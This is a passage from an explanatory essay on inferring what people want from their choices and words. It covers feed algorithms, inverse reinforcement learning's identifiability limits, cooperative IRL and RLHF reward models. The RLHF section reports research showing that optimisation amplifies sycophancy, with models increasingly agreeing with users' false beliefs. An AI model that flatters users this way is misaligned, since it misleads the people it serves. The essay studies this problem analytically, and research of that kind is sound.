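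The experiment also provides little evidence about temptation or embarrassment, because the lotteries gave people little reason to write one thing and do another. Ellis and Huang leave both to future research. The earlier choices, which they call revealed preferences, were answers to an experimenter's questions rather than behaviour from everyday life.

### Choosing between whole lives

Behaviour offers little direct evidence about some important preferences, because nobody gets to choose between complete lives. Economists can estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, explain that this isn't automatically better evidence than a survey, because people in dangerous jobs aren't typical, the jobs differ from safer ones in other ways,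 and people are bad at judging small changes in the risk of death.

Instead, they asked Americans to read pairs of life stories and say which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story was a few paragraphs long and ended in the person's death. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work to calculate how people trade one against another. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

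When people saw the same pair of lives again four weeks later, they chose the same one 74% of the time, a retest correlation of 0.49. The model's choices correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. Both figures are higher than the correlation between two people's choices (0.22) but lower than the retest correlation. The model seems to have learned what most people prefer rather than what each individual prefers. Telling it about the person's family situation and attitudes to work, money and risk made no meaningful difference.

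The model's trade-offs differed from people's more than one might expect from its choices. Relative to income, it valued a longer life about 45% more than people did when it answered immediately, and more than twice as much as they did when it reasoned first. Abdel Haq and colleagues couldn't rule out a true difference of zero for the immediate answers, partly because the estimates are imprecise.

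Abdel Haq and colleagues compared the model only with people's answers to the same questions, not with estimates based on pay or other behaviour. So the study doesn't show whether the stories or people's job choices better reflect what people want. They do suggest that what people write about their lives may sometimes be better evidence than their behaviour, because temptation and inattention affect how people behave.

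### What feeds show and what users say they want

Temptation is a particular concern with social media, where platforms mostly rank posts by how likely users are to engage with them, for example by liking, replying or lingering. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the two sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

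| Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |
| Author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| Author expressed hostility to the user's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |

*Selected results from Milli and colleagues.*

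Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so the audit doesn't support the general claim that engagement ranking gives people what they say they don't want. The ranking did conflict with users' stated preferences on political tweets, but only modestly. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the algorithm would get a higher rating than a random recent one about 45% of the time.

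Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the ten tweets that each user rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. It had about as much hostility towards the other side as the algorithm's feed did. The pool may have included few polite tweets from opponents, since it was small and half of it was picked for engagement. Still, asking people what they want to see doesn't necessarily remove their biases.

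The audit covered a single moment, so it couldn't show how a feed affects people over time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, after Twitter had become X, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 82% of those switched to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. But switching in either direction had no significant effect on people's wellbeing. The extra use may still have had some value, since a change in one app may be too small to affect how satisfied people are with their lives.

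People's actions can also conflict with each other. Many of the people who started on the chronological feed had presumably chosen it, since the algorithmic feed was the default, yet they used X more when they had the algorithmic feed. Their choice of setting and their usage suggest opposite preferences.

Users' behavior also depends on what the algorithm has already done. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after switching the feed off. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a campaign on a video platform changed at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15% in the campaign week, because the recommender adapted to the change. The rise in night-time use therefore probably doesn't reflect a sudden, stronger preference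 for watching videos at night.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how a platform could make its users worse off even if its only aim were to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Had the bowl held salad, the guest might have been glad of the refill.

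In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, a video appeals to the impulsive self and the user watches another without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each video, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. As long as it does, a video is worth v on average, and after that it is worth nothing. Every video also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of videos in a session is

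1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the user's expected net benefit, as judged by the reflective self, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the videos the reflective self wants, and the second covers those the user watches after the reflective self wants to stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if it expects a net loss.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.4 and q = 0.9. The reflective self wants ten videos on average and gains 0.4 from each, for a total benefit of 4. The platform then tries videos that are harder to stop watching but no better.

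| Videos on offer | p | Videos per session | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on the impulsive self | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Some pull | 0.50 | 11 | 3 |
| Strong pull | 0.75 | 13 | 1 |
| Pull that maximises viewing | 0.80 | 14 | 0 |
| Even stronger pull | 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| No pull, but interest lasts longer (q = 0.93) | 0 | 14 | 5.7 |

*An invented case, calculated with Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas.*

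If the platform treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users, it will keep increasing the pull until people watch 14 videos and get nothing out of it. With slightly more pull, they quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull changes, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. Sessions in the last row of the table are also 14 videos long, but the user is better off than at the start, so the platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

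Some pull can be good for users if the more gripping videos are also better. For example, if v = 1.4 + 0.4p, the user does best at p = 0.5, with 11 videos and a net benefit of 5. Viewing peaks at p = 0.88, with about 17.5 videos and no net benefit. A platform that started with dull videos would therefore help users at first by making the videos more gripping, but its early success might encourage it to increase the pull beyond what is best for users.

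In the model, users correctly foresee how long they will watch. If they don't, the result could be worse. At p = 0.9, a user who expected to stop in time would watch 19 videos, lose 5 per session, and keep coming back. In a 2022 experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found signs that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems.

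Kleinberg and colleagues also make a more basic assumption, that only the reflective self's preferences count, much as Frankfurt sided with the addict who wants not to act on a craving. If the impulsive self's enjoyment also counted, and each extra video gave it more than 1 unit of pleasure, longer sessions would be better for the user. The model therefore shows that viewing time is a bad guide to what the reflective self wants, but it can't show that only the reflective self's preferences should count.

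### When words are the worse guide

People's survey answers may not deserve so much trust either. In a 2009 study of an Australian DVD rental service, Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found that customers kept worthy films, such as documentaries, for longer than films that were simply fun. They had apparently meant to watch the worthy films but kept putting it off. A recommender that relied on those intentions would have sent them more films that they would put off watching.

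People may also give answers that make them look good. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this pressure by having 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 put together a news feed for an imaginary person. The feeds had more reliable sources than one designed to maximise engagement, and participants considered them more satisfying. But people may choose more virtuously for others than for themselves, as parents do when they serve vegetables, and no one had to live with these feeds. The study's sample can't show how common the conflict is, because it left out people whose words and behaviour agreed. (That removed only 4 of the 38 people who were otherwise eligible.)

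Content chosen for its social benefit can also make a feed less pleasant. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Some versions of the feed promoted posts that might appeal across political divides, and another added reliable news. On average, the changes slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties, by about 0.03 standard deviations. But people also reported slightly fewer positive experiences on social media, and the changes had no detectable effect on their wellbeing. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell a little, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day. The researchers chose the aims themselves, so the study didn't test giving users what they asked for. Many users might have supported those aims in a survey and still enjoyed the resulting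 feed less.

People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies comparing hypothetical and actual payments and found that the typical hypothetical amount was about 35% higher. But real payments, like survey answers, can reflect what people hope to do rather than what they will do. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier reported in 2006 that gym members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went so rarely that each visit cost them over $17, even though they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit.

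Stated preferences can also be a poor guide because of how they are collected. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), one group of users described the feed they wanted in an interview, and another specified it manually in a structured format. In the first group, 48% preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed and 29% preferred the baseline. In the second, the split was 33% to 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits Ellis and Huang's finding that short instructions leave out things a fuller description can supply. If a platform offers users a few settings and finds that they make little difference, that doesn't show that users don't know what they want.

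A stated preference is more convincing when people act on it while they aren't tempted. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, some participants received a tool for limiting their own future use of certain apps. They were free to ignore it, but on average the group cut its use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. An assistant could make a similar offer to the viewer who starts another episode every midnight and regrets it every morning, by asking him in the afternoon whether he wants it to stop suggesting episodes after eleven. If he says yes and leaves the limit on for months, that is much better evidence of what he wants than either his morning complaints or his late-night viewing. If he keeps turning it off, he may want the episodes more than he admits, or the limit may be too easy to remove.

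## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about values

If the midnight viewer keeps turning off his own limit, observing him for another month might not show whether he wants the episodes or wants to sleep and can't resist them, because both explanations predict he'll do it again. AI researchers have worked on the mathematics of this problem since the late 1990s, and many of their results apply even to a program that sees everything a person does.

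### Working backwards from actions to goals

In *reinforcement learning*, a program receives a score, called a reward, for what it does, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program observes someone's actions and looks for the rewards that would explain them. For engineers who only want to copy a skill, such as driving, it doesn't matter much whether those rewards match the driver's real goals, as long as the program drives well. But an assistant that acts for someone in new situations needs rewards that match the person's real goals.

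The usual set-up divides the world into states. In each state the person takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to another state. Chance may affect which state comes next. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, 100 points one step from now are worth 99 today. The learner is given the states, the odds of moving between them and the discount factor. It also has a record of what the person does, but has to infer the rewards.

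In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described a basic difficulty they called degeneracy, in which many different sets of rewards make the same behaviour optimal. One such set is complete indifference, where every reward is zero. Behaviour is optimal if no alternative would earn a higher expected total reward, so when every total is zero, anything the person does is optimal.

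Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. In a stranger case, a learner might infer that a man gains 990 points each time he arrives at the gym and loses 1,000 when he leaves, one step later. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is worth 990 points on arrival, so it cancels the gain and the man would behave the same way without either.

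Ng and Russell suggested choosing the rewards that favour the observed behaviour over its alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out rewards under which the person is indifferent between the options, but it's only a rule of thumb, since someone who always takes the bus may barely prefer it to the train.

### Noisy choice

People don't always choose what they like best, so many methods allow for mistakes. In the most common model, the probability of choosing an option a is

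P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over all the options),

where U(a) is the option's utility, or how much the person values it, including any rewards it leads to later. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney studies, which sets β to 1. Developers also use it to train reward models on people's comparisons.

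Suppose a user values tea at 3 and coffee at 1, and that β, which measures how strongly her choices follow her values, is 0.5. The probability that she chooses tea is e^1.5/(e^1.5 + e^0.5), or 73%. This probability depends only on β multiplied by the gap in utility, so people with very different utilities and values of β can produce the same data.

| β | Gap in utility | β × gap | Chooses tea |
|---|---|---|---|
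| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 73% |

*Three invented users with the same pattern of choices.*

A user who cares a lot about tea but chooses carelessly can make the same choices as one who hardly cares but chooses carefully. An assistant deciding whether tea is worth a detour can't tell from these choices which user it has.

Skalse and Abate (2022) report in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with the wrong β, the measure of how consistently a person chooses what they value more, still ranks every course of action correctly if the noisy-choice model is otherwise right. But this requires β to be the same for all of a person's choices. Suppose a woman values yoga at 0, swimming at 1 and running at 2. In the morning, when she is alert (β = 2), she chooses swimming over yoga 88% of the time. At night, when she is tired (β = 0.5),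 she chooses running over yoga 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout will put swimming at 2 and running at 1, and will recommend swimming, although she prefers running.

The learner was right about both pairs it had seen and wrong about the pair it hadn't. That fits another of Skalse and Abate's results. A learner using the noisy-choice model can recover the best behaviour in the situations it has observed as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. (A learner that assumes perfect choice has no such tolerance for error.) However, the inferred goals aren't guaranteed to give the right answer when actions have different consequences or the discount factor changes.

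More varied observations can remove some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that a noisy chooser's rewards can be recovered from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. The gym example suggests why. At a discount factor of 0.98, the charge for leaving is worth only 980 points when the man arrives, so each visit earns 10 points and he would go more often if the points were real. But an assistant rarely sees one person act under two known discount factors, and the method still relies on knowing how people choose.

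### One choice, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without assuming anything about how people choose. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns goals into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases. If π is the person's complete behaviour, a learner that knows π perfectly knows only that

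p(R) = π.

Here are four such pairs for the viewer who starts another episode at midnight.

| Reading | Value of the episode | Value of sleep | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Playing the episode |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Turning it off |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the episode regardless of value | Nothing in particular |
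| Short-sighted | 1 | 3, received tomorrow | Counts tomorrow's benefits at a quarter | A limit he sets in the afternoon |

*Four invented readings of one choice.*

He chooses 1 over 0 on the rational reading and −1 over 0 on the anti-rational one. Reversing both his goals and his way of choosing leaves this choice, and everything else he does, unchanged. His complaints the next morning don't rule out the anti-rational reading, because complaining is also behaviour, and on that reading it's another way of getting what he doesn't want.

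Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any goals, there is a planner that turns those goals into that behaviour. To prove it, they take a planner that ignores the goals and always produces the behaviour. Observing a person in more situations therefore can't identify their goals. This matters in practice because, whatever a learner does on the person's behalf, there are possible goals for which its shortfall from the best outcome is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

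When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the goals. Adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the goals, makes any such program generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The programs for the rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings are little longer than that, so these empty readings are close to the simplest possible. The rational one, for instance, gives the viewer a point for whatever he does and has him choose the action with the most points.

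A sensible reading probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how short-sighted he is, how much an irrelevant number changes what he'll pay, and so on. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". Their other argument doesn't depend on it. Any sensible reading has an opposite, with the goals and the planner both reversed, and specifying the reversal takes only a few extra characters. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite. (The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design one in which the right reading is the shortest, but they would have to know the right reading first.)

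The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't interpret people at all without assuming that they are largely rational. Someone who always acts against his supposed goals would then not have those goals, and the anti-rational reading would make no sense. I find this convincing, but it is itself an assumption about how goals relate to behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's point is that learners need such an assumption. It also doesn't solve the assistant's real problem of telling the rational viewer from the short-sighted one, since both are ordinary people.

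### What each way out has to assume

One remedy is to use what psychologists know about human error when inferring preferences from behaviour. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues did this for impatience, with a program that inferred people's preferences and their short-sightedness together. The designer of such a program must decide which habits are errors. Giving tonight four times the weight of tomorrow could be the viewer's mistake or part of what he values. The designer also has to know how large the error is in this person. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

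Evolution might supply some of that knowledge. Many apparent biases could have been good ways for our ancestors to pursue their goals with limited time and energy for thinking. If so, a learner could assume that people make good use of limited thinking, and infer their goals from there. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which the popularity of contraception suggests is wrong.

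People infer what others want every day, and they often agree in their inferences. An AI model could learn to make the same judgements from conversations and novels as well as from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people must share assumptions to be able to do this, but cite evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person. People's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. A learner that relied on human judgement to separate wants from errors would have the same instability. This matters less for clear cases, such as pressing the wrong button, than for unclear ones, such as watching late-night television.

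Looking inside the person could help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a full house at poker, and Bob has been betting as if he had something better. Alice calls. She might want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she might want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code and see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But brains don't have labelled variables, and even in a program this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning.

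### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A designer who accepts some of these assumptions will still get details wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that treating every kind of irrationality as random noise reduced the accuracy of the inferred goals much more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a simulated person chose a nearby reward over a distant one because she was too short-sighted to take the distant one into account. A learner that assumed her choices were noisy would conclude that the nearby reward was almost as good.

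*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal, a learner can in the worst case get a person's goals almost completely wrong, even if the person behaves almost exactly as its model predicts in every situation. Hong and colleagues constructed this case by making the person deviate slightly from the model in precisely the actions that the learner happened to record. Real people don't know which of their actions will be recorded, so this seems unlikely to happen by accident.

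They also found a condition under which the damage is limited. If θ is the set of numbers that describes the person's goals, and D is the average difference between how the person acts and how the model would act with the same goals (measured by a standard quantity called the KL divergence), then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D.

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to preferring vanilla as chocolate becomes more valuable to them. Under this condition, halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in the goals.

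However, the limit can be too loose to be useful. In a noisy choice between two options with β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If p never exceeds 75%, 2/c is about 11, but if p can reach 99%, it is about 200. This is because, when people choose very consistently, a tiny error in estimating how often they choose the worse option greatly changes how much they seem to care. Choosing the better option 99% of the time implies a utility gap of 4.6, while choosing it 99.9% of the time implies a gap of 6.9. Hong and colleagues' formula for short-sightedness gives even looser limits. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, D is only guaranteed to be below 500.

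Despite these limits, their experiments were encouraging. In simulated mazes and a moon-landing game, more accurate models of the person led to more accurate estimates of the person's goals. The same was true for ten human players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. But in each case the learner had to find only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. In the human experiment, the researchers also improved the model by mixing in a program they had trained to imitate those players. An assistant has many unknowns to work out and no correct model to mix in.

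Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two sets of goals from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action the same way. They proved that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor (how much future rewards count) or about how actions affect the world, nothing guarantees that the inferred goals are within 0.5 of the true ones. If we picture each set of goals as an arrow, a distance of 0.5 is a 60-degree angle between them.

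The gym points show how this can happen. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 thinks the points cancel, so it has no reason to leave them out. If the man's discount factor is really 0.98, they add 10 points to every visit. When the visit itself is worth only 1 point to him, this error outweighs what he wants. Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't remove the problem, because the learner could have used larger points. But this is again a worst case, and few people would propose such peculiar goals for anybody. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some kinds of goals in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the person's real goals aren't among them.

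They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measured errors. Two learners that value a holiday at 0.01 and −0.01 are numerically close but would give opposite advice. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one set of goals fits the data best, which is rarely true. Still, both pairs of results can be right. Small errors in the model do limited damage when there are few unknowns, one set of goals clearly fits best, and people's choices respond smoothly to what they want. Those conditions may hold for a landing game or a choice of routes to work, but they are a poor description of inferring what Ruth wants from her life.

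### One goal for a changing person

Most of this work gives each person a single fixed set of goals. If a person's preferences change, the learner treats the changes as noise and settles on an average. Suppose three women each order dinner once a week for 50 weeks, and the expected share of meat orders is 74% for all three. The first has a 74% chance of choosing meat every week. The second chooses meat 90% of the time for 40 weeks, then switches to choosing vegetarian food 90% of the time. The third eats out four weeks out of five, choosing meat 90% of the time when she does and vegetarian food 90% of the time at home.

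| Person | Meat orders over 50 weeks | Fixed-goal prediction for next order | Real chance that she orders meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lean | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Changed her mind after week 40 | 74% | 74% | 10% |
| Depends on where she eats | 74% | 74% | 90% out, 10% at home |

*Expected values for three invented people.*

For all three, the learner infers that β times the gap in utility is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1 in favour of meat. That's right for the first woman. For the other two, the true value is always 2.2 in one direction or the other, so the learner has mistaken changes in their preferences for weak preferences. It also now has the direction wrong for the second woman, and if it goes on averaging, its estimate will keep favouring meat for about another 30 weeks.

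The learner could instead count only the last ten orders. It would then quickly detect the second woman's change of mind, but its estimate for the first would typically be off by 14 percentage points instead of 6. The right number of orders to count depends on how often people change their minds, which the learner has to assume or estimate. If it allows for a new goal every week, it can fit every past order perfectly but can't predict future ones.

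For the third woman, the learner could keep separate preferences for eating out and eating at home, but not every difference between settings should be handled this way. Ruth usually wants the farm after night shifts. An assistant could record "wants the farm when tired" as one of her preferences, or it could treat tiredness as something that distorts her preferences. Her behaviour fits both interpretations, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

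### Systems that stay uncertain and ask

A system could consider several interpretations of a person's behaviour and ask the person, instead of settling on one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game based on this idea. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which depends on one or more numbers, θ, that only the human knows. The robot therefore gains by finding out what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it.

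This changes what the human should do. In one of their examples, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumed she was working alone would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Someone who knows that an assistant is learning from her may therefore act differently from someone who doesn't, and an assistant that ignores this could misread her.

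The human in this game knows θ from the start, and it never changes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculations practical for larger problems and dropped the assumption that the human acts rationally. But the method still requires the human to have full information, so although it allows for people who pursue what they want imperfectly, it doesn't cover those who haven't worked out what they want.

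If people construct their answers, asking can make an assistant more confident without telling it anything. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that a user prefers quiet hotels to central ones. It asks, assumes that her answer is 90% reliable, and hears "quiet". Its confidence should then be

(0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 93%.

Suppose an assistant is 60% confident that a user usually prefers quiet hotels. It asks her, and she says "quiet". If it asks again the next week and gets the same answer, its confidence rises to 99%, and it will probably stop asking. But suppose the question mentions a noisy street, and 80% of people say "quiet" when asked this way, whichever kind of hotel they usually prefer. Then her answer is no evidence of her usual preference, and the assistant should still be at 60%. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the wording is the same and she may remember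 what she said.

It is more useful for the assistant to vary the question, perhaps mentioning the noisy street one week and the long walk into town another. If she says "quiet" every time, the assistant has better evidence that she prefers quiet. If her answer changes with the wording, the assistant has learned that she has no settled preference to discover. A standard cooperative learner can represent someone who values both hotels equally, but not someone who strongly prefers whichever one the question makes attractive.

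Asking someone which hotel she prefers can be worthwhile even if she has no existing preference, because a hotel still has to be chosen. Moran argued that a person who answers such a question may be making up her mind. If she picks the quiet hotel, the assistant should book it because she chose it, but should not record a preference for quiet hotels and keep booking them for years. Similarly, Ruth's instruction to accept the farm can settle what her assistant should do even if no fixed θ lay behind her eleven earlier answers. For a decision this large, though, it would be reasonable to ask her again a few days later.

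## Training AI models on people's judgements

When an assistant asks Ruth about the farm, it learns from one person about one decision. But before Ruth uses it, its developers have usually trained it on thousands of judgements from other people, most of whom saw each pair of responses only once. The harm from unstable judgements at this stage depends largely on whether their errors are random or in the same direction.

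### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides into three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good responses. Next, people compare responses to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any response. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

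The reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry formula from the kidney studies, in which people prefer the response that scores g points higher with probability 1/(1 + e^−g). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 75 out of 100 people prefer a short answer to a long one, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. The gap would be the same if one person preferred the short answer 75 times out of 100, or if everyone preferred it but a quarter clicked the wrong button.

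The last stage can strengthen this lean until the model almost always follows it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an ideal case in which the trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(k × r), where r is the response's score and k measures how hard the developers push for high scores. Suppose the model originally gave the short and long answers equally often. At k = 1 it gives the short one 75% of the time. At k = 3 it does so 96% of the time, so users would hardly ever see the long answer, even though a quarter of the judgements favoured it.

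The people making the judgements may also have been chosen because they share the developers' views. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a flexible cut-off of 75%. Such raters may be consistent because they are good at applying someone else's standard, so their consistency is little evidence of how stable users' own preferences are.

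### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

Random mistakes bring the scores of two responses closer together but don't change which response is ahead. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how many such mistakes a reward model can tolerate. He took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and randomly reversed up to half of the labels, which record the response each rater preferred. He then trained two small reward models, with 86 million and about 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 other comparisons with unaltered labels.

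| Labels reversed | Recorded support for a response that 90% prefer | Score gap this implies | Drop in the smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | – |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

*The last column is from Wu; the middle columns apply the Bradley–Terry formula to an invented pair.*

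The average gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one. Wu presents this as a hidden failure because accuracy, the standard check, barely changes as the gap shrinks. But accuracy depends only on which response is ahead. In the invented pair, the gap also halves when about 19% of labels are wrong, yet the more popular response stays ahead until half of them are. Much of the apparent failure is therefore the model's robustness to random error.

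The errors still made the reward models somewhat worse. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked a fifth of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored their picks with the model trained on the original labels. Picking improved these scores less as errors increased, and not at all when 50% of labels were reversed. Each model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, but that would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four.

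Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did much more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%. This could be a concern because people are least reliable on close calls, but the test more closely resembles a bias that all raters share than indecision. Wu reversed every label on those pairs, while someone with no view would get only about half of them wrong.

Shared biases are the bigger danger because collecting more judgements doesn't remove them. Suppose 62% of raters prefer a response that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The agreeable response then scores 0.5 higher. If the original model agreed with such beliefs 20% of the time, the trained model will agree 65% of the time at k = 4 and 97% at k = 10. A million more ratings would only make the 62% estimate more precise. Shapira and colleagues prove that a small amount of optimisation makes this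 behaviour more common if agreeable responses score higher on average. In their experiments, such score gaps were common and predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

Passing moods can add random error or a shared bias to raters' judgements. One rater's bad morning has little effect among thousands of other judgements. But if hours of reviewing distressing material make most raters favour soothing responses, the reward model will learn to favour them too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to look for this effect, but they have no data yet showing that it happens.

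### One score for several situations

Some apparent noise comes from factors missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what day it is, or which instructions the rater was following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that a response is preferred to the others.

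Suppose a user is in a hurry on 60% of occasions.

| Situation | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry (60%) | Brief answer | Full answer | Full answer with appendix |
| Has time (40%) | Full answer | Full answer with appendix | Brief answer |

*Rankings for an invented user.*

The brief answer beats both the full answer and the version with an appendix 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The full answer beats the brief one 40% of the time and the version with an appendix every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the full answer first, although the user prefers the brief answer to it 60% of the time. Without the version with an appendix, the brief answer would have ranked first.

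The full answer is a decent compromise, since it's never her last choice. But on a retest she would switch between the brief and full answers 48% of the time, almost as often as someone tossing a coin, even though her preferences in each situation don't change. An assistant that knew whether she was in a hurry could give her what she wanted every time.

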